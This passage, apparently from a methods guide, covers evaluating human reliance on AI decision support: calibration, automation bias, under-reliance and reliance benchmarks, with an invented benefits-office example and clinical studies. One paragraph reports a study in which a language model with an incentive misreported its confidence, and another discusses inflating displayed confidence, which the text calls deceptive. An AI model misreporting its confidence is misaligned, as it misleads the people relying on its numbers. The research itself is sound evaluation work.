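Studies report ranking ability more often than calibration, and reporting guidelines are meant to close gaps of this kind. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) published the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, which replaces a 2015 version and covers both regression and machine learning. DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early trials of decision support in clinics, covers the stage after the model has been tested on its own. Vasey (2022) argues in *Reporting guideline for the early-stage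 clinical evaluation of decision support systems* that a system's effectiveness depends partly on how users interact with it, so its evaluation has to go beyond the model's mathematical performance.

### Why a reader needs calibration more than a cut-off does

Suppose every score from the benefits model is twice the true frequency, so that only 20% of claims scored 40% contain an error. The designers of an automated system can easily compensate by moving the cut-off from one third to two thirds. The system then makes the same decisions it would have made with correct scores.

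A caseworker who takes the number at face value has no such protection. With a cost ratio of 2, the caseworker compares 40% with the one-third threshold and suspends payment. But four in five of these claims are sound, so suspending has an expected cost of 0.8, while paying has an expected cost of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The caseworker applied the threshold correctly but, because the 40% was wrong, chose the option with twice the expected cost.

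Two measures of usefulness that Van Calster and colleagues describe differ in the same way. Net benefit uses the threshold implied by how bad a missed case is relative to a false positive, so miscalibration near that threshold lowers it. Expected cost uses whichever cut-off works best on the data. When they counted a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false positive, which implies a threshold of 10%, the best cut-off for ADNEX was 6%, presumably because its scores were too low. An automated system could use 6%, but a surgeon who had 10% in mind and read a score of 8% would choose the conservative operation. Net benefit is therefore the better measure for a model whose scores people will read.

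Theory supports reading a calibrated score literally. According to *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025), people who act on perfectly calibrated predictions as if they were true have no regret, meaning that no other way of responding to the same scores would have served them better on average. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) adds that people can treat a perfectly calibrated prediction as though it were the best possible, even if it is uninformative.

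Readers can sometimes correct for a distorted score. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people learned to compensate when an AI's confidence was too high or too low but still rose with its accuracy. They struggled when confidence fell as accuracy rose. This learning needs feedback, but a caseworker may not hear the outcome of a suspended claim for months, if ever. New staff would also have to learn the correction from the beginning.

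### When the reader also has a view of the case

Calibration guarantees good decisions only if the reviewer knows nothing relevant beyond what the model knows, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. But one of the main reasons for having a reviewer is that they may have information the model lacks.

An invented example shows how calibration can be inadequate for such a reader. Caseworkers phone 200 claimants before looking at the model's scores, and they come away from each call either reassured or worried. The model is perfectly calibrated, and it scored 100 of the claims at 40% and 100 at 60%.

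| Claims with a serious error | Score 40% | Score 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **After a reassuring call** | 19 of 50 (38%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| **After a worrying call** | 21 of 50 (42%) | 52 of 60 (87%) |
| **All** | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Perhaps the claims scored 60% involve a large bank deposit, which a phone call can usually explain, while those scored 40% involve undeclared earnings, which a call reveals little about. After a reassuring call, the claim with the higher score is the safer one. With a threshold of one third, the caseworker should pay it and suspend the one scored 40%. Almost nobody would do that, because it means treating a higher score as a reason for less concern. If caseworkers follow the best rule under which a higher score never counts in the claimant's favour, the loss from their mistakes is 91 units, compared with 84 under the correct decisions.

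*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that such cases exist even when the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence is a sound guide on average. The paper's remedy is human alignment, which means that the condition never becomes less common as the model's score and the reviewer's confidence rise. With perfect alignment, a reviewer who always gives more weight to higher scores can make the best possible decisions. Human-aligned calibration combines human alignment with ordinary calibration.

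One way to achieve it is to calibrate the scores separately for each level of the reviewer's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the caseworker would record a view after the call, and the system would then display 38%, 42%, 20% or 87%. The office would have to collect these views before showing the score, and it would need enough outcomes to calibrate each level.

Evidence for alignment is encouraging but limited. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks, including dating paintings and recognising cities. With the model's advice, people ranked cases better than they had alone on all four tasks, but they beat the model only at recognising cities, the task with the best alignment. The tasks also differed in many other ways, and the pair advised caution about the result.

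Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then ran an experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), in which 703 people played a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random was red or black, and could change the guess after seeing a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence. The experimenters varied alignment by biasing which cards players saw. When a player's first guess was the wrong bet, the final guess was right at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups. Another group kept the poorly aligned cards but saw AI scores corrected by multicalibration, which raised the share of right guesses by only about 2 points. The 2-point gain is the better guide to what an office could achieve, because an office can correct the scores but can't control what its caseworkers notice.

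Alignment may also help people learn how to act on a model's scores. If reviewers have four levels of confidence and a model shows ten possible scores, a reviewer without alignment has to learn the right action for each of 40 combinations. With alignment, the reviewer only has to learn one cut-off score for each level of confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, proved that alignment makes learning faster. They then ran learning algorithms on data from the two earlier studies. The algorithms that assumed alignment made fewer serious mistakes on seven of eight data sets, although alignment was imperfect. However, these tests used algorithms rather than people, and the algorithms saw every outcome whatever they decided. Many real reviewers would not get that feedback because of selective labels.

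*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites a proof that any non-trivial fixed rule for merging calibrated predictions from two sources will do worse than the weaker source in some situations.

### Exaggerating the model's confidence

If people misread calibrated scores, a designer might distort the scores to get better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on the same four kinds of task. They first observed 246 people, who changed their answers only about half the time after seeing advice. They used these data to model how people use advice, then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate, and found that the display should overstate confidence.

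They then recruited 50 new people in the US for each task and showed them either the original or the exaggerated confidence, chosen at random. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a follow-up in the UK, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

The exaggeration probably helped because participants were ignoring advice that was better than their own judgment. Before seeing the advice, they were right 64% to 73% of the time, while the advice, an average of earlier participants' answers, was right 78% to 90% of the time. Anything that made people follow it more often would therefore tend to help. But if a reviewer has information that the model lacks, the same exaggeration could discourage good overrides. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts.

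Exaggerating the score also deceives the person reading it. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept this and do not recommend the method for practical use. A caseworker who sees 80% when the true figure is 60% can no longer apply the office's cost ratio, and may have to defend a suspension with a number the office knows is false. Multicalibration also changes the displayed score, but the new score is still a true frequency among similar claims on which the reviewer holds the same view.

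Work since 2025 gives further reasons to avoid distortion. Participants in *Learning to Trust* learned to correct for overstated confidence, so the benefit of exaggerating may fade as reviewers gain experience. Exaggeration may also affect how people judge themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's stated confidence. This worsened self-assessment among people who were already overconfident but less confident than the AI.

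Whoever produces the score may also have different interests from the reader. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) analyses such a forecaster and shows that the same events can have more than one perfectly calibrated set of predictions. A vendor required to provide calibrated predictions may therefore still have some room to steer decisions. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a language model with an incentive to misreport its confidence did so at nearly every level of actual confidence, even when its underlying estimates were calibrated. The misreporting removed most of what users could have gained by delegating to the model, and even the most sophisticated user could not recover most of the lost information. An evaluator therefore has to test the number the reviewer sees, which may differ from the model's internal estimate.

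### Probability, band, recommendation or set

The form of the output determines what the evaluator has to check.

| Output | What the reader learns | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | How likely the condition is | Calibration over the whole range of scores |
| **Risk band** | Roughly how likely it is | How common the condition is in each band |
| **Yes/no recommendation** | Which side of the designer's threshold the case falls on | Error rates, and whether the reader shares the designer's cost ratio |
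| **Set of possible answers** | Which answers the model cannot rule out | How often the set contains the right answer, and how large it is |

A probability leaves the reader to weigh the consequences of each decision, which is useful in the benefits office because a suspension would hurt some families far more than others. A band works well if its edges match the points where the decision changes. A "medium" band from 20% to 50% would mix claims the office should pay with claims it should suspend. A recommendation gives even less information, because claims scored 34% and 95% get the same flag. But if the office cannot show that its scores are calibrated, a recommendation with known error rates is safer than a precise-looking percentage.

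Prediction sets are useful when there are many possible answers, as in diagnosing a rash. The usual method is conformal prediction. The designer takes cases with known answers that the model has not seen and measures how poorly the correct answer fits each one, for example as one minus the probability the model gave it. The designer then finds the level of misfit that 95% of these cases do not exceed. For a new case, the set includes every answer that fits at least that well, so a larger set means more uncertainty. The set will contain the right answer about 95% of the time, provided new cases resemble the old ones. But Hullman and colleagues stress that this is an average, and the sets may miss the right answer more often for some kinds of patient. A set also does not show which of its answers is most likely. For a benefit claim, where the only answers are "error" and "no error", a set containing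 both would not show whether the chance of error was 40% or 60%.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with three tasks: naming objects in awkward photographs, identifying emotions in online comments and classifying names in sentences. People who saw conformal sets were more accurate on all three than people who always saw the model's top three answers, although both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, and their length showed how unsure the model was. Nobody in the trial saw probabilities, so the trial does not show that sets are better than a calibrated probability. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) found that on easy images sets helped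 people no more than the model's single best answer did, and sometimes less. Sets had some advantage on images unlike the model's training images, especially when the sets were small.

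## Measuring how far reviewers follow the model

A caseworker who follows a flag when other evidence should have outweighed it shows automation bias. A caseworker who rejects model output they should have followed shows the opposite fault, under-reliance. One office can have both problems, and an average over all its decisions may hide them.

Automation bias takes two forms. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on wrong advice, for example by suspending a flagged claim even though the payslips in the file show it is valid. In an omission error, the reviewer misses something because the model did not point it out, as can happen when a radiologist looks less carefully at a scan the software left unmarked. Caseworkers in the benefits office cannot make omission errors because they never see the unflagged claims.

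### Recording the judgement before and after

To measure reliance, the evaluator first asks the reviewer to decide a case without seeing the model's output. The evaluator then shows the output, and the reviewer makes a final decision. The cases need known answers that depend on neither the model nor the reviewer.

After seeing the model's advice, a reviewer can stay right, stay wrong, change from wrong to right or change from right to wrong. The evaluator counts these outcomes separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose the benefits office tests its caseworkers on the 170 flagged claims, mixed with unflagged ones so that caseworkers can't tell a claim is flagged just because they received it. The results for the flagged claims might be as follows.

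| Caseworker's decision | Flag correct (80 claims) | Flag false (90 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before and after** | 56 | 54 |
| **Wrong, then right** | 16 | 0 |
| **Right, then wrong** | 0 | 18 |
| **Wrong before and after** | 8 | 18 |

The caseworkers' 18 changes from right to wrong may be commission errors, and their 8 rejections of correct flags may be under-reliance. They also judged 18 sound claims erroneous both times, but the flag did not cause those mistakes.

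The caseworkers made 128 right decisions before seeing the flags and 126 after, so their accuracy fell slightly. After seeing the flags, they suspended 18 more sound claims but missed 16 fewer errors. If a missed error counts as twice as harmful as suspending a sound claim, the total harm from their mistakes fell from 66 units to 52.

Evaluators should also make the same count for unflagged claims. A caseworker makes an omission error when they spot a mistake in a claim but let it pass after learning that the model raised no flag. Testing for this requires a set of known mistakes that the model missed, and the office gets only 20 of those per 1,000 claims.

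Reviewers who write down an opinion before seeing the model's output might become less willing to change it. Evaluators can instead have the same person judge each case twice, some weeks apart, once with the output and once without. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) used both methods with radiologists and found no evidence that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality.

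When reviewers give a number, the evaluator can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate).

A caseworker who starts at 20%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 30% has moved a quarter of the way to the score, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. The weight is 0 if the caseworker ignores the score and 1 if they adopt it. It does not measure whether the move was an improvement, and it is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's.

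### Why agreement is a poor measure

An easier measure is how often final decisions match the model's output. In the example, they match on 108 of the 170 flagged claims, or 64%. But the caseworkers' decisions matched on 74 of those claims before they saw the flags. The rate also doesn't show which flags they accepted. It would be 64% whether they confirmed all 80 correct flags and 28 of the false ones, or all 90 false flags and only 18 of the correct ones.

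Measuring acceptance separately for right and wrong advice helps, but it doesn't show what people would have decided alone. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 clinicians, most of them nurses, 21 fictional cases, each with an AI recommendation. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones. They did not record their own diagnoses before seeing the recommendations, so a clinician who accepted a wrong one may have abandoned a better diagnosis or may not have had one.

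Asking people how much they trust the model can't replace measuring how far they follow it. The clinicians reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones.

### When following the model is reasonable

A reviewer who changes a right answer to a wrong one is not necessarily biased. Suppose a model is right on 90% of claims and a caseworker on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 claims in 100, and the model will be right on 27 of these and the caseworker on 7. If all mistakes are equally bad and the caseworker cannot tell which of these claims the model has right, the best policy is to follow the model every time. This corrects 27 of the caseworker's decisions and makes 7 right ones wrong. An evaluator who counted only those 7 would report a 7% rate of automation bias, even though the caseworker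 had followed the best available policy.

An evaluation therefore needs to compare the decisions that the model's advice made worse with those it improved. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 scenarios and could revise them after seeing an AI recommendation. Graded against clinical guidelines, 25.5% of the plans improved by at least one grade and 3.0% got worse. If the physicians had been more suspicious of the AI, they might have avoided some of the harmful changes, but they would probably have missed more of the improvements.

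An evaluator can call a reviewer's change from a right answer to a wrong one a bias only after showing that the reviewer had evidence that should have prevented it. A caseworker whose file contained payslips contradicting the model had such evidence, while one with an empty file had nothing to set against a usually reliable model.

### A benchmark for reliance

Many studies define appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which nobody can do reliably without already knowing the answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this definition also leads to contradictions. In several experiments, people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed the AI too little. Yet most of their mistakes came from accepting wrong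 advice, which suggests that they followed it too much.

Guo and colleagues instead define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. In the benefits office, caseworkers first disagreed with the flag on 96 claims and changed their minds on 34, a reliance level of 35%.

To judge whether 35% is too high or too low, the evaluator imagines an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's recommendation and the model's. This decision-maker does not know the answer but knows how often each recommendation is right in similar cases. Suppose that a tax record in the file conflicts with the stated income in 34 of the 96 disputed claims, and that 20 of those 34 contain a serious error, compared with 4 of the other 62. With the threshold at one third, an ideal caseworker follows the model on the 34 claims and ignores it on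 the other 62.

| How the office decides the 170 claims | Harm in units |
|---|---|
| **Always follow the model** | 90 |
| **Always follow the caseworker's first judgement** | 66 |
| **What the caseworkers actually did** | 52 |
| **Ideal choice between the two** | 40 |

The baseline is the better of the two fixed policies, at 66 units, and the benchmark is the ideal choice between the two recommendations in each case. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is 26 units, which is the most the office could gain by choosing case by case. The real caseworkers gained 14 of those 26 units.

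The caseworkers lost the other 12 units by following the model on the wrong claims, not by following it too often or too rarely. They followed it on 34 claims, as many as the ideal caseworker would have. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss, and here it is 12/26, or 46% of the possible gain.

Reliance loss is the loss from following the model too often or too rarely. To calculate it, the evaluator finds the result an ideal decision-maker would get by following the model exactly as often as the real people did. Suppose the caseworkers had changed their minds on 17 claims, picked at random from the 34 with a conflicting tax record. The expected harm would be 53 units. Nobody following the model 17 times could do better with the same information, so the 13 lost units would all be reliance loss.

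The two losses need different remedies. Telling the original caseworkers to be more sceptical would not help, because they already followed the model the right number of times. They need to know that a flag deserves more weight when the tax record conflicts with the claim.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on law school admission questions and reached a different conclusion by separating how often people followed the AI from which questions they followed it on. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

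The benchmark's accuracy depends on how well the study estimates what a case reveals. If every case is unique, as with free text, an ideal decision-maker fitted to the study's own data can match each case to its known answer, which makes real people look worse than they should. Guo and colleagues used this version for their main results, then checked their conclusions with a cautious version that sorts cases into broad groups. The cautious version would be a better starting point for an office. The framework also allows only a choice between the two recommendations, whereas an unsure caseworker can ask the claimant for more evidence.

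### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an influential mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main part were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%. Sánchez also cites evidence that readers' accuracy fell when an AI missed a cancer, which omission errors would explain.

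The fall in accuracy is large, but it compares different mammograms, so it does not show how many of the mammograms with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have misread unaided. The 2020 paper *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer* has a similar problem. On the hardest grade of tumour, pathologists were right 76% of the time alone and 31% of the time when the model's output was wrong. But the 76% covers all tumours of that grade, and those the model got wrong were probably harder than average for people too.

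Comparing the same cases with and without the advice avoids this. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both ways. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Experience seems to protect people from following wrong advice, but each group made only 30 of these readings, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study were still clearly susceptible.

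*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a real model's mistakes instead of invented wrong advice. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with the model's estimate on the screen. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

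Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. In the 560 judgements with AI, the pathologists switched sides to match the model 67 times, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times (7% of the judgements) from right to wrong. The caseworker in the invented example of the 90% model also switched from right to wrong in 7% of cases, but gained 27 right answers for every 7 lost, while the pathologists lost more right answers than they gained.

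However, their estimates moved closer to the true percentage on average. This is possible because only changes that cross the 25% line count. Moving from 60% to the correct 45% does not count as a gain, while slipping from 26% to 24% can count as a loss. The denominator of the 7% also includes cases where following the model could not have changed an expert's answer from right to wrong. That could happen only when the expert began right and the model was wrong, so the rate among those cases must be higher.

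Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The experts switched from right to wrong in 19 out of 280 judgements both with and without the countdown. But under time pressure, the average distance from the true value in those switched judgements rose from 19 to 28 percentage points, and the experts gave the model's estimate more weight overall. More experienced participants gave it less weight.

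Training people about AI may not be enough to protect them from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got error-free recommendations, while the other got deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

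Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained errors in some cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, it averaged about 62% on the cases with errors.

The trial had no group working without AI, which makes the result harder to interpret. If unaided physicians would have scored 62% on those three cases, the wrong advice did no harm, and the physicians in the trial only missed out on good advice. If unaided physicians would have scored 80%, the wrong advice badly misled those in the trial, and only this would be automation bias.

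### What a control group adds

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all with conditions that are hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to each consultation and produced suggestions, and whether the physician saw them was decided at random.

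The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where physicians could see it, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of these (56.9%). When the suggestions were hidden, so that physicians could not follow them, physicians still matched the wrong one in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%). The same misleading symptoms had presumably led both the physician and the assistant to the same mistake. The 56.9% therefore probably includes many physicians who would have made the same diagnosis without seeing the suggestion.

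Seeing the advice can explain at most the difference between the two rates. After adjustment, that difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), which was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to distinguish no effect from a large one.

In the published counts, when the assistant was right, physicians matched it in 82% of consultations if they saw the suggestion and 64% if they did not. Seeing the advice raised agreement by about 18 points when it was right and about 16 points when it was wrong. These unadjusted figures from a small trial suggest that physicians were not very good at telling good suggestions from bad ones. They still benefited overall, because the assistant was right more often than wrong. The adjusted share of consultations in which at least one of their three permitted diagnoses was correct rose from 62.3% to 74.6% with the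 advice.

Some researchers measure automation bias without accounting for these coincidences. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. By that rule, the Spanish physicians would have had a 40% automation bias rate even though they never saw the advice.

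A control group would also have helped in the pathology experiment. People who estimate the same percentage twice rarely give the same answer, so some experts would have crossed the 25% line in the second round even without the model. A group that made both estimates unaided would have shown how many.

### Under-reliance and algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, tested for it by changing only the source of the advice. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection, followed by a test result. They presented the result as an AI prediction in half the design and as an equally accurate dipstick urine test in the other half. Physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI,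 and about a third largely ignored it.

In the experiment, this was clearly under-reliance compared with the dipstick, since both signals carried the same information. In a clinic, though, a physician might have good reason to doubt a vendor's accuracy figures for a new tool while trusting a test they have used for years.

Agarwal and colleagues studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet access to the AI's predictions did not improve diagnosis on average. The radiologists moved towards the predictions, but not far enough, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also kept giving weight to their own first assessments, although the AI was often more accurate.

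People who underweight good advice lose some of its benefit but should still do better than they would with no advice. In the radiology experiment, however, advice made diagnoses worse when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a second mistake, in which radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own observations even though both came partly from the same X-ray.

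Suppose 10% of claims at the benefits office contain an error, and a large unexplained deposit is six times as common among erroneous claims as among sound ones. A caseworker who sees such a deposit should put the chance of an error at 40%. If the model flagged the claim only because of the same deposit, the chance is still 40%. A caseworker who treats the flag as separate evidence of equal strength counts the deposit twice and arrives at 80%. An evaluator should therefore check whether reviewers know which facts the model has already used.

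A grading experiment shows that people can also defer more to a machine than to a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark a piece of student work that already had a recommended mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers received work that deserved 8, so the recommendation was harsh, while others received work that deserved 2, so it was lenient. Teachers were randomly told that the recommendation came from either a colleague or an AI.

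Goulas and colleagues call their main outcome the grading fairness gap. It is the absolute difference between the teacher's final mark and the fair mark, so it does not directly measure agreement with the recommendation. A teacher who awarded 10 for work worth 8 would have a gap of 2 despite completely rejecting the recommended 5. A teacher who left the recommended mark unchanged would have a gap of 3 in either scenario.

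When the recommendation was harsh, the average gap was about 1.4 points if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. The result held when Goulas and colleagues accounted for whether marks were too high or too low, so the wider gap means that teachers left the student's mark closer to the unfair 5. When the recommendation was lenient, the gap was about 1.9 under the colleague label and 1.8 under the AI label, but the difference was not statistically significant.

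Teachers corrected the AI less than the colleague when it was harsh and about as much when it was lenient. Algorithm aversion would have led them to correct it more. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI seemed more competent, but their evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both scenarios, and they gave these ratings after choosing a mark.

The experiment isolates the effect of the label. Every teacher saw a recommendation, so the experiment cannot show how far either recommendation moved teachers from the mark they would have given alone. For the benefits office, this means checking separately whether caseworkers accept flags that hurt claimants and whether they accept a model's all-clear, because an average over the two could hide a bias against claimants.

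### From seeded errors to practice

Laboratory experiments include a lot of wrong advice because researchers need enough of it to study. In the invented test, a model that was wrong 2% of the time would make only 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases on its own. If reviewers switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 4 of them, the true rate of such switches could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. Planting errors solves this problem and lets researchers test what makes people more likely to follow wrong advice.

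The measured effect of the advice on decisions depends on how many errors the researchers planted in it. Suppose reviewers change a right decision to a wrong one in 20% of the cases where the advice is wrong, and correct a wrong decision in 10% of the cases where it is right. If 30% of the advice is wrong, 1,000 cases will produce 60 new errors and 70 corrections, so the advice hardly seems worth having. If 2% is wrong, the same reviewers will make 4 new errors and 98 corrections. An evaluator should report the two rates separately, then combine them with the proportion of wrong advice in the workplace to estimate the effect there.

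The proportion of wrong advice varies even within one office. Of the benefits model's flags, 53% are false, so an experiment in which half the advice is wrong would be fairly realistic for caseworkers who review flagged claims. But only 2.4% of unflagged claims contain an error, so a test of omission errors in which half of the unflagged claims were erroneous would be unrealistic.

The rates may also change outside the laboratory. People who meet a wrong suggestion every few minutes have reason to stay alert, whereas someone who has seen 200 correct ones in a row may stop checking. If so, laboratory studies underestimate automation bias. They may also overestimate it, because participants have no real patient to worry about and usually cannot order another test or ask a colleague. Time pressure differs too. Rosbach and colleagues note that in clinics it comes from heavy caseloads, not a countdown.

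The mix of cases can also affect how far reviewers follow the model. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how radiologists respond to AI and to a high frequency of cancer, using mammograms from a group of women of whom half had the disease. By comparison, radiologists in the MASAI screening trial found cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women screened with AI support.

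Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. A researcher who swaps in a wrong diagnosis may choose one that the patient's symptoms clearly contradict. Real models often fail on the cases that people find difficult, as the hidden suggestions in the Spanish trial showed. Errors collected from the model's past use are therefore better for testing than invented ones.

There is still little evidence from working clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot used before specialist consultations. The researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments, but a classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had its help from notes by those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the test compared the general character of the notes and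 did not track what happened when the chatbot was wrong. A physician could accept one dangerous suggestion in a hundred without making the notes look any different. A single laboratory session also cannot show whether reviewers gradually lose the skill they need to catch such errors.

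## Testing ways of presenting the output

The caseworkers in the invented test followed the model on claims where it was wrong, so a new screen or a new order of work would have to help them tell correct flags from false ones.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people before they accept advice, so they have to think about the case. One way is to make the reviewer commit to a judgement before seeing the model's output. A caseworker who sees a flag first may read the payslips looking for an error, while one who has already read them can treat the flag as further evidence. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI. But people often find the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

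In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested having people judge each case before seeing the recommendation of an AI that gradually became less accurate. The participants, 18 final-year medical students and 30 physicians, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but set its recommendations by hand. Across four blocks of ten sounds, the number of correct recommendations fell from nine to six, then five, then none. In the last block, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a clue that something was wrong.

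Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before hearing the sound. The others classified the sound first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Accuracy across both groups fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Classifying first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who classified first got 52.08% right, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the recommendation first.

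In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they rejected the AI. Those who had answered before seeing the recommendation still ended up agreeing with it 48% of the time. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because their unaided first answers had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, and they had switched from right answers to wrong ones after seeing the recommendation.

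Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes in the system. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

The experiment does not establish that judging first does harm. The published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points for the gap in the last block, so there may have been no real difference. But any benefit was probably small, even though an independent judgement ought to help most when the AI malfunctions.

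*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders using an AI that was right about 80% of the time. In the study, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. After everyone had seen the AI's output and made a second decision, the order made no significant difference to accuracy in either group.

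The order may still have affected deference. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Showing the AI's output first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points when a language model explained the diagnosis, the largest rise for any type of explanation. Among the public, the average rise was 8.4 points, which was not significant after adjustment. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

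That conclusion is too strong. Each physician saw only a few images with wrong advice, and a physician who misdiagnosed them all could count as deferential even if the AI had no influence. Without the AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so most would probably have misdiagnosed those images on their own. Xu and colleagues do report that physicians did worse on images with wrong advice when the AI's advice came first, but the effect was too small to show up in final accuracy.

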